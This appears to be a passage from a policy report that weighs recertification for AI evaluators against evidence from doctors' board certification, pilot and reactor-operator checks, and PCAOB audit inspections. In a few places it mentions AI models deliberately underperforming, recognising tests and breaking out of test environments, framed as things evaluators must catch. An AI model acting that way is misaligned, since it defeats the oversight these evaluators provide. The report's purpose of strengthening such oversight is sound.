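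*Association between physician time-unlimited vs time-limited internal medicine board certification* (Hayes, Jackson and colleagues, 2014) compared 71 internists who had time-limited certificates with 34 who had lifetime ones. The doctors worked across four hospitals for military veterans and cared for 68,213 patients. The two groups did not differ significantly on any of ten measures, which included cancer screening, blood pressure control and the use of aspirin after a heart attack.

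This study is smaller and harder to interpret. The intervals for some measures were wide. For aspirin, the odds ratio was 0.98 with an interval from 0.58 to 1.68, so the study could have missed a sizeable benefit or harm. The interval for bowel cancer screening was narrower, from 0.89 to 1.01, so any benefit was probably small. The veterans' hospitals also monitor their doctors' performance closely, which could provide any benefit that recertification adds elsewhere.

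The difference in experience between the two groups also makes them hard to compare. The doctors with lifetime certificates had certified about 30 years earlier, and the others about 15. The researchers adjusted for years since certification, but the groups hardly overlapped on that measure because every lifetime certificate dated from before 1990 and every expiring one from 1990 or later. The adjustment therefore had to rest on an assumption about how care changes with age. Before the adjustment, the older doctors with lifetime certificates did better on three of the ten measures, which would be unexpected if doctors declined badly without retesting.

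### How selection can imitate a benefit

Supporters of recertification most readily cite *Associations Between American Board of Internal Medicine Maintenance of Certification Status and Performance* (Gray et al., 2018) as evidence of better care. It followed 1,260 internists who had certified in 1991, and compared the 786 who had kept their certification twenty years later with the 474 who had let it lapse. ABIM paid for the study, which used the records of 85,931 Medicare patients from 2009 to 2012.

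Of eligible women whose doctors had kept their certification, 72.0% had a mammogram every two years, compared with 67.8% of those whose doctors had not. After adjustment, the difference was 4.6 percentage points (confidence interval 2.9 to 6.3). The certified doctors' patients with diabetes were also more likely to have their blood sugar tested twice a year, by 4.2 points (2.0 to 6.5), and to receive all three recommended kinds of care, by 3.1 points (0.5 to 5.7). Only the difference in eye examinations could easily have been due to chance.

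These gaps are real, but recertification may not have caused them. All 1,260 doctors faced the same requirement, and the two groups differed in how they responded to it. The gaps could instead reflect a selection effect, meaning that they come from who joined each group rather than from what the group did.

Suppose there are 1,000 doctors with equal numbers of patients. Half run well-organised practices and screen 75% of eligible women, and the other half are less organised and screen 65%. The doctors learn nothing from recertifying, but organised people are better at meeting deadlines, so 400 of the organised doctors renew their certification and only 200 of the less organised doctors do.

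The 600 who renew screen 71.7% of their patients on average, because two-thirds of them are organised. The 400 who lapse screen 67.5%, because only a quarter of them are organised. The gap of about four points is much like the one in the study, even though renewal had no effect on anyone. If the board forced all 400 lapsed doctors to renew, the overall screening rate would stay at 70%.

Researchers can adjust for such a gap only to the extent that they can measure its cause. They know a doctor's age, sex and place of training, but rarely whether the practice has a nurse who calls patients about missed appointments. Gray and colleagues list such unobserved differences as a limitation of their study.

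The gap can still help a patient choose a doctor. In the invented example, a patient who picks a doctor with a current certificate is more likely to get a well-organised practice, whatever the reason. But this works because renewal is partly voluntary. If every doctor had to renew, holding a certificate would no longer distinguish one from another, and only exam results could. The same would apply to a client choosing an AI evaluator. A voluntary certificate like the OSCP+ could be a useful sign of quality even if it didn't improve evaluations, and making it compulsory could make it less useful as a sign.

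A large registry of procedures to open blocked arteries let researchers separate heart specialists who had never been certified from those whose certificates had lapsed. Patients of doctors who had never been certified were somewhat more likely to die in hospital than patients of certified doctors, but the study found no such increase for patients of doctors with lapsed certificates. Teirstein, Cohen and Kirtane, in *Journal Club MOC Literature Review*, take this as support for the first exam but not for renewal. Cohen cautions that doctors with lapsed certificates performed only 5% of the procedures, so the study could have missed a moderate difference.

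### The critics and the boards

Teirstein, a cardiologist who calls himself an opponent of maintenance of certification, is president of the National Board of Physicians and Surgeons, which offers doctors a rival way to keep a certificate without retaking an exam. He asked two experienced clinical researchers to review the main studies with him: Cohen, who described himself as neutral, and Kirtane, who described himself as of two minds. The three largely agree about the evidence, which makes their review more useful than one might expect given Teirstein's position.

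Their main complaint is about how the boards present the research. Teirstein believes that most of the research is honest, even though most of its authors are well-paid employees of the boards, but that the boards draw conclusions in their marketing that they cannot support. ABIM's own list of studies supports his complaint. ABIM's *Maintenance of Certification* states that doctors who maintain certification provide better care, and under the heading "Impact of MOC" it lists the 2014 study that found no change in preventable hospital stays. It omits the study by Hayes and colleagues from the same issue of *JAMA*.

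The list also includes the only randomised trial that the three reviewers had to assess, which ABIM funded and the *Archives of Internal Medicine* published in 2007. Chance, rather than doctors' diligence, decided which practices completed a recertification module on improving asthma care. Patients in the module group were no more likely to collect prescriptions for inhaled steroids, which was the main outcome (odds ratio 1.0), and were less likely to receive a written plan for managing their asthma. They talked more with their doctors about what triggered attacks and reported milder symptoms, but the difference in symptoms was no longer significant after adjustment. Cohen thinks this difference was very likely a false positive, since the researchers had tested many outcomes.

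The trial was rather small and tested a module rather than an exam. It gives reason to doubt that every component of a recertification programme helps, but it provides little evidence about retesting itself.

Critics disagree about whether better evidence is possible. Sensible Medicine argues that ABIM could randomise doctors to its programme or to ordinary continuing education. Teirstein thinks a proper trial is impossible because doctors would know which group they were in. Sensible Medicine seems right. If doctors work harder because an exam is coming, that is part of the effect a regulator wants to know about. The people who count deaths and prescriptions from records also don't need to be told which doctors took the exam.

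The boards reply that the critics' alternative, continuing education that doctors choose for themselves, has a weaker basis. ABMS cites research showing that people judge their own knowledge badly, and that the weakest performers judge theirs worst. A doctor who doesn't know that a treatment has changed will not choose a course on it. In the boards' view, a certificate based on hours alone shows only participation. This is a strong argument that self-directed education is weak, and the finding that required hours of education had no relation to disciplinary action supports it, but it cannot show that exams work.

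ABMS concedes that studies of outcomes range from finding no association to finding strong ones. It counts the $167 saving as a real benefit that could add up to billions of dollars a year, and notes that nearly all the evidence concerns the old ten-year programme, not the new one. ABMS could also have given more weight to a 2008 study of blood pressure treatment in patients with diabetes, by researchers with no apparent tie to the boards. When a patient's blood pressure was too high, doctors who had certified or recertified within the past ten years strengthened the treatment at 22.5% of visits, compared with 16.9% for other doctors. The doctors' age did not explain the gap. Selection might still explain it, since some of the recently certified doctors had chosen to renew, but Cohen found no obvious flaw in the study and gave it extra credit for its independence.

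The evidence that the new assessment improves care still comes from doctors' own reports. In ABIM's *Survey finds many physicians report learning and changing patient care due to* (2025), 95% of participating doctors reported learning from the questions, and 73% of general internists said the assessment had led them to change, or intend to change, how they treated patients. Doctors can easily report an intention without acting on it. The 2025 and 2026 studies that used patients' records all compared high scorers with low scorers, and none appears to have compared doctors who had to take the assessment with doctors who did not.

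### British doctors renew without an exam

Since December 2012, doctors in the United Kingdom have had to "revalidate," normally every five years, to keep their licence to practise, so the stakes are higher than in American board certification. Each year they meet an appraiser, usually another doctor, to discuss a file of evidence about their work, but they do not sit an exam. The file covers their continuing education, efforts to improve their practice, serious incidents, complaints, and feedback from colleagues and patients. A senior doctor known as a responsible officer then makes a recommendation to the General Medical Council (GMC), the regulator, which decides whether to renew the licence.

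This system reviews what doctors have done at work, which an exam cannot do. But it depends on doctors compiling their files honestly and on appraisers being willing to challenge a colleague. Doctors can choose which projects to describe, and they may be unaware of the mistakes that matter most.

The GMC commissioned an independent evaluation from UMbRELLA, a group of universities and other bodies, which published its final report in 2018. Regular appraisal had been patchy before revalidation but had become normal for nearly all doctors. In a survey of more than 26,000 doctors, about four in ten said they had changed their practice, behaviour or learning after their latest appraisal. Many doctors doubted that revalidation improved care, and patients did little beyond filling in feedback forms. The evaluation relied mostly on surveys, interviews and administrative records, and did not show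 that patients became healthier or safer.

The British evidence is weaker than the American evidence on the main question, whether recertification improves care. The whole profession came under the rule within a few years, which left no comparison group like the American internists with lifetime certificates. The evaluation does show that a regulator can get almost an entire profession to submit to regular review of its work.

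The British experience does not suggest that an exam would have done better either. The General Medical Council's *A review on the impact of licensing examinations for doctors in countries comparable to the UK* covered the exams that doctors take before they may practise. It found some correlations between scores and later performance, but 50 of the papers it reviewed offered mainly reasoning or opinion, with little evidence that the exams were valid.

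### What a regulator can take from medicine

The medical evidence supports using a well-made exam to find people who may be doing poor work. The evidence that requiring everyone to retake the exam will improve their work is much weaker. The best comparison of doctors with and without the requirement found a small saving and no effect on preventable hospital stays. Nobody seems to have run a randomised trial of the exam itself, although certificates have been expiring for more than three decades.

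Retesting may matter more in AI evaluation than in medicine, because AI evaluation changes far faster. The studies of opioids and diabetes drugs give this some support, since high scorers adopted new practices sooner. But those studies relied on a guideline that defined the new practice, an exam that specialists had refined over many years, and Medicare records of what each doctor did for thousands of patients. AI evaluation has none of these. A new exam for evaluators might be worse than ABIM's at detecting differences in competence, and its makers would have trouble finding out if it was.

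Medicine's move to frequent questions with feedback is the part of its recertification system most worth copying, since people at least learn what they have missed while they can still use the information. Its benefits for patients remain unproven, so a regulator would be copying it because the research on memory is good and the burden is light.

Besides setting exams, a regulator could measure how well people do their work. In July 2002 the body that accredits American hospitals began measuring their performance in a standard way. Buscemi and colleagues report that over about two years, the share of heart attack patients who received aspirin on arrival rose from 78% to 93%, and that the gains came in the hospitals that had started lowest. There was no comparison group, so some of this might have happened anyway. But the 15-point rise is more than three times the gap in mammography between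 doctors who kept their certificates and those who didn't. The equivalent for AI would be to give several evaluation teams the same model with known flaws and compare what they report.

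## What do renewal rules for pilots, nuclear operators and financial auditors show?

US airline pilots and nuclear reactor operators have to perform parts of their job in front of an examiner, whereas doctors renew their board certification mostly by answering questions. The pilots' and operators' checks are therefore the best working models for a practical assessment of AI evaluators. Financial auditors' work is closer to an AI auditor's. US accountants don't resit their qualifying exam, but a regulator inspects their finished audits.

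### How airlines recheck their pilots

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires all pilots at airlines and charter operators to complete regular training and checks to ensure they are competent in the specific aircraft they fly, according to its *Removal of Check Pilot Medical Certificate Requirement* (2024). The examiners, known as check pilots, are pilots the FAA has approved for their knowledge, experience and demonstrated ability.

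US federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, require airline captains to pass a proficiency check every 12 months in the type of aircraft they fly. Every six months, they must also pass a check or complete an approved simulator course. The check covers a set list of manoeuvres, many of which can be performed in a simulator. Captains must also pass an annual "line check," in which a check pilot assesses them on at least one flight over a normal route.

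Copilots have a lighter schedule. They need a proficiency check or a simulator course every 12 months, and a check or a course that simulates a whole flight every 24 months. Because training can replace the check each time, a copilot could keep flying for years on training alone. Many large US airlines follow an FAA-approved alternative, the Advanced Qualification Program, which has its own schedule of training and checks.

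If a pilot fails a manoeuvre, the examiner can give extra training on the spot and then retest that manoeuvre, along with any others that seem necessary. A pilot who still can't perform satisfactorily may not fly for the airline until they pass a check.

Pilots must stay in practice between checks. Anyone who has not made three takeoffs and landings in the aircraft type within the last 90 days must make three under a check pilot's supervision, including a takeoff with a simulated failure of the most critical engine. Active pilots meet this rule just by doing their job. A similar rule for AI evaluators would identify people who had kept the title but stopped doing hands-on work.

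### How reactor operators requalify

Under the rules in the eCFR, US reactor operators must follow a continuous requalification programme in cycles of at most 24 months, with a comprehensive written exam in each cycle and an operating test every year. The licence lasts six years, covers only the facility named on it and ends when the operator leaves their employer. Part 53, a separate set of reactor rules in the eCFR, also limits cycles to 24 months.

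Operators must also work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter. Those who fall short must work 40 hours on shift under another operator's direction, including a full tour of the plant, before resuming their duties.

A nuclear plant's owner writes and grades its operators' requalification tests, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) checks the owner's work. The NRC's *Licensed Operator Requalification Program and Licensed Operator Performance* (2024) calls for at least two inspectors or examiners to review each programme every two years, usually with a week on site. They review a written exam, at least ten practical tasks and four simulator scenarios, and watch the plant's staff give and grade an operating test. If more than 20% of the written questions reviewed are flawed, they review a second version of the exam.

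Cheating is a particular concern because different crews sit the exam in different weeks. Plants write several versions, and inspectors look for questions that come up too often. They also check that anyone who failed received more training and then passed a new test. If more than 20% of operators or crews fail, the NRC records a deficiency in the operators' knowledge and abilities. At 50%, it may inspect the plant's whole training programme. If the NRC loses confidence in the plant's exams, it can run one itself.

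When employers write the tests, the questions come from people who know the work, but employers also have an incentive to make the tests easy. The NRC's reviews limit that incentive, and a regulator without its own experts could not do them.

Nuclear plants grade whole crews as well as individual operators in the simulator. NRC inspectors watch how clearly the operators communicate, whether they act in time and how well the supervisor directs them. An AI evaluation team could do a similar exercise to test whether its specialists can explain their findings to one another.

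NRC inspectors also observe operators in the real control room, normally four times a year at each site and preferably during risky or unusually busy periods such as a reactor startup. This could reveal an operator who performs well in the simulator exam but takes shortcuts at work.

### Which skills fade without practice

Pilots retain some skills much better than others. In a 1971 experiment, researchers trained pilots to fly on instruments, stopped them from flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots could still read the instruments and handle the controls, but they were much worse at remembering procedures, keeping track of their position and recognising when something was wrong.

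Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, found a similar split between aircraft control and navigation among pilots who left much of the work to automation. They tested 16 active Boeing 747-400 pilots with an average of nearly 18,000 flying hours. With the automation off, the pilots controlled the aircraft fairly well, even though most rarely practised flying that way. But when they had to navigate without the flight computer, only one completed the arrival, the approach and the aborted landing without a significant error. Three descended below the published minimum altitude.

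The researchers also secretly disabled the system that would have warned the crew, then made instruments fail. When all the airspeed readings became wrong, 15 of the 16 pilots followed them until the aircraft's stall warning went off. Half of the pilots resolved the problem after no more than two stall warnings, while the others had between four and 13.

All 16 were active airline pilots, so they were subject to recurrent training and checks. Seven reported that their training at least sometimes included puzzling instrument readings, but they handled the failures no better than the others. With so few pilots, Casner and colleagues could easily have missed a moderate benefit, and they relied on the pilots' own accounts of their training. The researchers suggest that airlines may practise only a few familiar failures, which would not prepare pilots for unfamiliar ones.

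An experiment offers some support for this explanation. Twenty airline pilots practised engine and rudder failures in a simulator for about half an hour. Half practised the failures in a predictable order and knew what was coming, while the other half practised varied failures with less warning. All twenty then flew a new scenario that combined the problems in an unexpected way. Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable practice. The test came soon after the practice, so it doesn't show how long the advantage lasts.

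These results suggest that if an exam for AI evaluators repeated familiar faults, a good score would show little about how candidates would handle a new one. An evaluator who has to notice that a benchmark is broken, or that a model is deliberately underperforming, faces a task similar to that of a pilot who has to doubt an instrument.

Working regularly is not always enough to maintain a skill either. *Flying the Needles* (2016) tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a manual landing approach. Long-haul pilots, who make few flights a month and use automation heavily, flew less accurately than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted performance better than total flying experience did. In *Diminishing Skills?* (Gillen, 2010), 30 airline pilots flew five basic instrument manoeuvres without automation, and their performance fell below the standard for an airline transport pilot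 certificate, which every airline captain must hold.

AI systems now run many evaluations and grade the answers, so human evaluators may lose skills much as pilots do when they rely on automation. Someone who supervises hundreds of automated test runs a week might rarely read a full transcript or build a test by hand. This is an inference from pilots, and nobody seems to have measured the effect among evaluators. But the possibility weakens the argument that regular work on new models makes retesting unnecessary.

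The pandemic grounded many pilots, which gave researchers a rough natural experiment. Fortune (2021) reported that Rajee Olaganathan of Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University had searched a database of incident reports for cases involving a lack of proficiency. She found one in the eight months before March 2020 and ten in the next eight, all about problems with landing. The numbers are tiny and pilots may have become more willing to report such problems, but airlines were flying much less, which should have reduced the count.

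The decline seems to have been temporary. An analysis of flight data, *What can we learn from severity index on flight data monitoring* (2024), also found that proficiency declined as the pandemic began, but the severity of recorded events then levelled off or fell. In *The role of self-study in addressing competency decline among airline pilots*, a survey of 234 grounded pilots, respondents had expected their manual flying skills to suffer most, but they regained them quickly once they resumed flying. Neither study can separate the effect of retraining from the effect of going back to work.

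Time away does not predict skill loss very well. *Cognitive Skill Degradation* (Lubold, Finseth and colleagues, 2024), a study for the FAA, compared three groups of eight pilots: those with recent experience, those away for six to 12 months, and those away for 12 to 24 months. Knowledge of how the automated systems work and interact seemed especially likely to fade. Pilots who had been away longest gathered and combined information slightly less often, but Lubold and colleagues concluded that time away was not the only cause of the decline. A fixed interval between tests is therefore only a rough guide to who needs testing.

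This research shows that skills fade and that practice matters. It doesn't show how many accidents the checks prevent, because the rules cover every US airline and leave no comparison group. The same is true of reactor operators. The main argument for their tests is that they closely resemble the job.

### Why a simulator check is believable

Pilots' and operators' tests have several features that make a pass or a fail meaningful. AI evaluation shares them only in part.

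| Feature | Pilots and reactor operators | AI evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Known tasks | Regulations list the manoeuvres and emergencies | Known for routine checks, such as sealing off a test network, but not for drawing out unknown abilities |
| Realistic setting | Simulators copy the cockpit or control room | Candidates can use real models and tools, but a model with planted flaws may not resemble a new one |
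| Clear scoring | Examiners can measure speed, altitude and whether the crew followed procedure | Clear if the examiner planted the flaw, but otherwise a failure to find one is ambiguous |
| Stable job | An aircraft type or reactor can stay in service for decades | Developers release new models every few months |

Realism is the easiest of these for AI evaluation to match. A flight simulator needs motion, visual displays and a copy of the controls, but AI evaluators already work on computers, so an examiner could give candidates the software they use at work and a publicly available model. Keeping the exercise up to date would be harder. Nuclear plants must test their simulators against the real plant and correct the differences, and NRC inspectors check that they do. An AI exam would need similar maintenance, but it would have to keep up with new models every few months.

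Evaluators are harder to score than pilots. Casner and colleagues counted an altitude error when a pilot strayed more than 300 feet from the assigned height, and any two examiners with the same flight data would agree on that. Two experts who read the same evaluation report can disagree about whether the evaluator tried hard enough to get a dangerous answer. Examiners could avoid this disagreement by planting a flaw and checking whether the evaluator finds it, but only for the kinds of flaws they know how to plant.

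Aviation rules tie each pilot check to one type of aircraft. A certificate for AI evaluators could hardly work this way, because a developer might replace a model before examiners had built a test around it. A certificate for a kind of work, such as testing AI agents in isolated networks, would last longer.

Repeat tests also make sense for pilots because most will never have an engine fail on takeoff with passengers aboard, so they cannot stay practised at handling it through ordinary work. Some parts of AI evaluation are similar. An evaluator might go years without a model breaking out of a test environment, and then have minutes to recognise what is happening, cut the connection and preserve the records. Examiners could define that task, simulate it and time it. Aviation probably supports regular retesting more strongly for this task than for anything else an AI evaluator does.

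### Accountants renew by hours

A financial auditor checks a company's accounts against accounting rules and states whether they are fair. Like an AI auditor, the auditor depends on the client for records and usually for payment, and writes for investors who can't see the evidence. In the United States, auditors qualify as certified public accountants (CPAs) by passing a demanding exam, which they don't have to retake. States typically require around 40 hours of continuing education a year, often counted over two or three years.

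There seems to be little good evidence on whether these hours improve audits. Their effect is hard to measure because almost all practising CPAs must complete them, and those who do more than the minimum may be more diligent to begin with. Barrios (2022), in *Occupational Licensing and Accountant Quality*, studied entry requirements instead, using state laws that raised the education a new CPA needs from 120 to 150 college credit hours. Judging by their later careers, accountants who qualified under the stricter rule were no better than those who had qualified before. College courses for students differ from short courses for experienced auditors, but the result shows that requiring more hours does not reliably produce better professionals.

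Some auditors have logged training hours without doing the learning. In 2019 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, fined the accounting firm KPMG $50 million, partly because its auditors shared answers to internal training exams. Some also changed the exam software's settings to lower the pass mark, and at times passed with fewer than 25% of answers correct. In 2022 the SEC fined EY $100 million after its auditors cheated on exams, including tests of professional ethics.

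These cases are also an argument against any recertification exam taken online at work. Pilots can't share the answers to a simulated engine failure in the same way, because an examiner watches them fly. AI evaluators would find it especially easy to cheat on a written exam, since they work every day with models that could answer most of the questions. A supervised practical assessment would cost more, but its results would be easier to trust.

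### How the PCAOB inspects audits

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Each year, it must by law inspect the firms that audit more than 100 public companies. It must inspect other firms at least once every three years. Its inspectors choose some of a firm's audits, mostly ones that look risky, then read the working papers and question the people who did the work.

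Inspections of audit firms often find problems. The PCAOB reported that in 46% of the audits it reviewed in 2023, the firm had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The figure fell to 39% in 2024, and from 26% to 20% at the four largest US firms. Inspectors pick risky audits, so these rates are higher than the rate across all audits. A deficiency means the auditor had too little evidence to approve the company's accounts, which may still have been correct.

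All the auditors responsible for these deficiencies worked for firms whose staff had to meet professional education requirements. So a profession with a hard entry exam and compulsory training can still produce a lot of inadequate work, and without inspections nobody would know how much.

Inspectors' judgements also seem to reflect real differences in audit quality. *Do Practitioner Assessments Agree with Academic Proxies for Audit Quality?* (Aobdia, 2019) compares confidential inspection data with 15 measures that researchers use to judge audits from outside. Only three were clearly related to both the PCAOB's findings and those of the firms' internal inspections, but one of them, whether the company later had to correct its accounts, is probably the most important. The weak relation between the other measures and the inspection findings is a reason for caution about studies that rely on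 those measures.

### Do inspections make audits better?

PCAOB inspections began alongside many other reforms, so simply comparing audits before and after 2002 would not isolate the effect of inspections. Researchers have instead used differences in which auditors the PCAOB could inspect and when it inspected them.

Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, studied foreign companies listed in the United States. Their auditors all had to register with the PCAOB and follow its standards, but some governments, including China's, would not let its inspectors in. Auditors the PCAOB could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business and to report serious weaknesses in a client's financial controls. Their clients' accounts also had fewer signs of manipulated earnings.

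This is better evidence than comparing auditors who volunteer for inspection with those who don't, because governments, rather than auditors, decided who could be inspected. However, other differences between the countries that refused access and the rest may also have changed over the same years, such as how strictly they enforced their own laws.

Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017) found that after the PCAOB inspected foreign auditors, their audits of clients not listed in the United States also improved. The PCAOB had no authority over those audits. This suggests that the firms changed how they worked, because improving only the files that inspectors might check should not have benefited other clients.

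*Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2020) compared companies already under the PCAOB inspection regime with similar ones that were not yet under it. This was possible because companies came under the regime at different dates, depending on who audited them, when their financial year ended and when the PCAOB first inspected the auditor. Once a company came under the regime, its share price responded more strongly to news about its earnings. Investors seem to have trusted the numbers more, though this doesn't prove that the numbers were more accurate.

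DeFond and Lennox (2017), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, studied what auditors did after inspectors criticised them. Audit firms with more deficiencies later issued more adverse opinions on clients' financial controls, specifically for clients whose accounts turned out to contain misstatements. So the auditors had become better at identifying bad controls, rather than just failing more clients to protect themselves. They also charged higher fees, probably because they did more work. The effect was concentrated in 2010 to 2012, when the PCAOB paid special attention to these audits.

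Inspections may also raise quality by driving weak auditors away. DeFond and Lennox (2011) found that more than 600 small audit firms left the market for public company audits after the 2002 reforms. On average, these firms had done worse work than those that stayed, and their former clients received better audits from their new auditors. The reforms also required firms to register and imposed other duties, so inspections were probably only part of the reason firms left.

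Each of these studies has weaknesses, but they use different designs and mostly reach similar conclusions. They also examine whether the rule changes the work, which is what a regulator would want to know. The best study of compulsory recertification for US doctors found no effect on preventable hospital stays. The evidence for inspecting audits is therefore stronger than the evidence for retesting professionals, although no study appears to have compared the two directly.

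### What inspections miss

Auditors often complain that inspections make them document everything, including steps that add nothing, because inspectors may treat undocumented work as not done. AI evaluators could face the same problem. An inspector could easily check that an evaluator recorded every prompt, but would struggle to judge whether the prompts were good. A team that feared a bad report might spend its time on records instead of trying unusual attacks.

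Inspection findings can also take years to become public. Under the 2002 law, the PCAOB keeps criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret for 12 months and publishes them only if the firm fails to fix the problems. It inspected Deloitte in 2007 but did not publish these criticisms until October 2011. A four-year delay would make a report on an AI evaluator almost useless to anyone choosing an evaluator, though the evaluator could act on private feedback much sooner.

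Clients may ignore inspection reports. Lennox and Pittman (2010), in *Auditing the Auditors*, found that companies did not seem to treat PCAOB reports as a useful sign of an audit firm's quality. Companies had responded more to the results of the earlier system, in which audit firms reviewed one another. Those reviewers were practising auditors and gave an overall verdict, while the PCAOB's inspectors were independent but published less about a firm's general quality. An AI inspectorate would also have to choose between current practitioners, who have rivals and friends among the people they inspect, and full-time officials, whose skills may go out of date.

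Inspected firms can also cheat. KPMG's 2019 fine was partly for using confidential information from former PCAOB employees to learn which of its audits inspectors would review, so that its staff could improve the files beforehand.

Inspections work only if someone acts on the findings. In 2024 the SEC shut down the audit practice of BF Borgers, a small Colorado firm, for fraud that affected more than 1,500 company filings. PCAOB inspectors had already found deficiencies in the firm's audits, but it could still take clients. Its owner was a licensed CPA, so the entry exam and renewal rules had not prevented the fraud either.

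For AI, the biggest obstacle is the lack of agreed standards. PCAOB inspectors compare an audit with detailed written rules on evidence. An AI inspector would have few such rules for judging whether a model is dangerous, but could still check, for example, whether the evaluators confirmed that the test network was sealed, whether each task had a solution, whether they varied their questions, and whether the report's conclusion followed from its evidence. METR found serious weaknesses in Anthropic's risk report by reading it this way, without an official standard. Inspectors may also have the records they need, since California will require registered auditors to keep the documents behind their results for at least ten years.

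### Biofuel auditors in a young market

When the EU created a market for sustainable biofuels, it needed auditors for a subject that few people had audited before. *Informing Possible Futures for the use of Third-Party Audits in AI Regulations* (Faveri and Auld, 2023) describes how the EU found them. Under a 2009 directive, biofuels counted toward national targets only if they produced at least 35% less greenhouse gas than fossil fuels, rising to 60% for some fuels by 2018. Producers could prove this through private certification schemes, which sent independent auditors to check them. The European Commission decided which schemes were acceptable.

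At first the Commission asked for little more than evidence that a scheme's auditors were independent and had suitable general and specialist skills. It approved seven schemes in 2011, and by 2014 there were 19. In 2015 the EU added annual reporting and required schemes to publish a list of the organisations that audited for them. By 2022 the Commission's assessment protocol contained more detailed competence criteria, and the Commission also expected schemes to provide training courses and monitor whether auditors' training was up to date.

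The EU therefore maintained auditors' competence through the schemes rather than by examining individuals itself. This let it raise its demands as it learned more, without writing an exam for a field that was still developing. But according to Faveri and Auld, one drawback was that schemes that had spent money on consulting a wide range of interests had to compete with simpler, industry-run schemes that could aim to meet only the EU's requirements.

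The European Court of Auditors, which checks the EU's spending and policies, concluded in 2016 that the certification system was not fully reliable because the Commission's approval and supervision of schemes were weak. The Commission had checked each scheme's documents before approving it but had not checked how the scheme worked in practice. The later training rules responded to a real problem, but they do not show that the audits improved. A regulator that let private bodies certify AI auditors could make the same mistake if it approved a good syllabus without checking any of the audits.

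### Retesting, training and inspection compared

| | Retesting people | Requiring training hours | Inspecting finished work |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it shows directly | What someone can do under test conditions | That someone attended, or claims to have attended | What a team did on a real job |
| What it can miss | Carelessness, pressure from clients, skills outside the test | Whether anyone learned anything | Rare emergencies, and good work that nobody recorded |
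| Strongest evidence | Close resemblance between the test and the job for pilots and operators | Little evidence of better work | Several studies that link PCAOB inspections to better audits |
| Main requirement | Tasks that examiners can define and score | A list of courses and a way to check attendance | Access to records, and standards for judging them |

AI credentials mostly rely on training hours, the weakest of these safeguards. Training can still be a useful way to spread news. If a laboratory discovers that models now recognise a common test, a short compulsory briefing could reach every evaluator within weeks, while a new exam would take months to write. But attending the briefing should not count as proof that an evaluator can apply it.

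Inspection suits the ordinary work of AI auditors best. It covers the whole team, including people who would never sit an exam, and can expose problems unrelated to competence, such as a client that withheld records or a conclusion that went beyond the evidence. It also takes less of good evaluators' time than preparing for an exam would, as long as inspectors ask for records the evaluators already keep. Because the field is small, inspectors could review a much larger share of frontier AI audits than the PCAOB can of company audits.

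Practical retesting is most useful for situations that inspectors rarely see. If no model has broken out of a firm's test environment in the past three years, the firm's files contain no record of how its staff would respond. The nuclear industry deals with this by having inspectors watch operators run the real plant and having operators practise in a simulator for accidents that may never happen there.

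## What would recertification cost, and whom would it shut out?

Retesting takes more of people's time than inspection does. Researchers have estimated the cost in detail for American doctors, and most of it was time rather than fees.

### What doctors pay

*A Cost Analysis of the American Board of Internal Medicine's Maintenance-of-Certification Program* (Sandhu, Dudley and Kazi, 2015) estimated that maintaining certification would cost internists an average of $23,607 each from 2015 to 2024. About a tenth of that was fees, and the rest was the value of the doctors' time. According to HealthLeaders Media, the board had suggested a cost of $200 to $400 a year, which is a fair estimate of the fees but leaves out the time.

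Nobody had precisely measured how long doctors spent on the programme, so Sandhu and colleagues took the midpoint of ABIM's own range, 12.5 hours a year. They added an hour and a half for paperwork and tripled the total in the year of the exam. For a doctor with one certificate, this averages about 17 hours a year. They valued each hour, including hours of free time, at the doctor's wage plus benefits, because economists assume that people value free time at least as highly as paid work.

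The result depends heavily on these assumptions, and the interval around the average runs from $5,380 to $66,383. The estimate for all internists together was $5.7 billion over ten years. It rose to $8.4 billion when the researchers assumed 20 hours a year for the learning modules, and fell to $4.4 billion when they valued doctors' time a quarter lower.

Specialists pay more, mainly because they take extra exams. The average cost was $16,725 for a general internist and $40,495 for a specialist in cancer and blood diseases. The specialty endorsements that Brundage and colleagues propose could raise costs for AI evaluators in the same way, since someone who tests models for both cyberattack and bioweapon risks might have to renew two.

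These costs come to slightly more than 1% of a typical doctor's salary. Sandhu and colleagues calculated that MOC would have to save $2,692 per doctor per year to pay for itself. If the renewal requirement saves Medicare $167 per patient a year, as the 2014 study suggested, the savings on about 16 Medicare patients would cover the cost for one doctor. A burdensome scheme can therefore be good value even if it improves each case only slightly, though the $167 estimate is uncertain.

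### The revolt that made ABIM back down

ABIM's fee for general internists rose from $795 in 2000 to $1,940 in 2014, according to *Medical specialty certification in the United States*, a paper critical of the boards. That year ABIM also began to require 100 points of activities every five years instead of every ten, and some activity every two years. It planned to list doctors with lifetime certificates who stayed out of the programme as "not meeting MOC requirements."

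Nearly 23,000 doctors signed a petition against the changes, and a lawsuit accused the boards' umbrella body, ABMS, of unfair trade practices. In February 2015 ABIM's president wrote to internists, "We got it wrong and sincerely apologize." ABIM (2015) announced that it was suspending its requirements on practice self-assessment, patients' views and patient safety for at least two years. It also promised to hold enrolment fees at or below their 2014 level through at least 2017, and to accept most ordinary continuing education. It kept the exam, the higher fees and the number of points required.

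ABIM therefore suspended the parts of the programme closest to doctors' daily work and kept the written test. *Primary care physicians' perceptions of practice improvement as a professional responsibility* (2018), a later survey of 627 primary care doctors, helps explain why the practical parts were so unpopular. In it, 55% agreed that the programme's practice improvement projects can help improve care, but 75% said they take too much time. A practical assessment for AI evaluators could meet the same resistance because, although more relevant than a multiple-choice exam, it would probably take longer.

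Doctors still complain about maintenance of certification (MOC). *MOC patient outcomes* (Hudes, 2026) describes a hospital doctor who spends 150 hours a year on compliance, but she is hypothetical and the figure is not data. Hudes, a gastroenterologist, is more persuasive about lifetime certificates when he asks why the boards exempt tens of thousands of older doctors if rechecking is essential for safety. The founders of an AI scheme would be tempted to exempt themselves too, and younger evaluators would be right to object.

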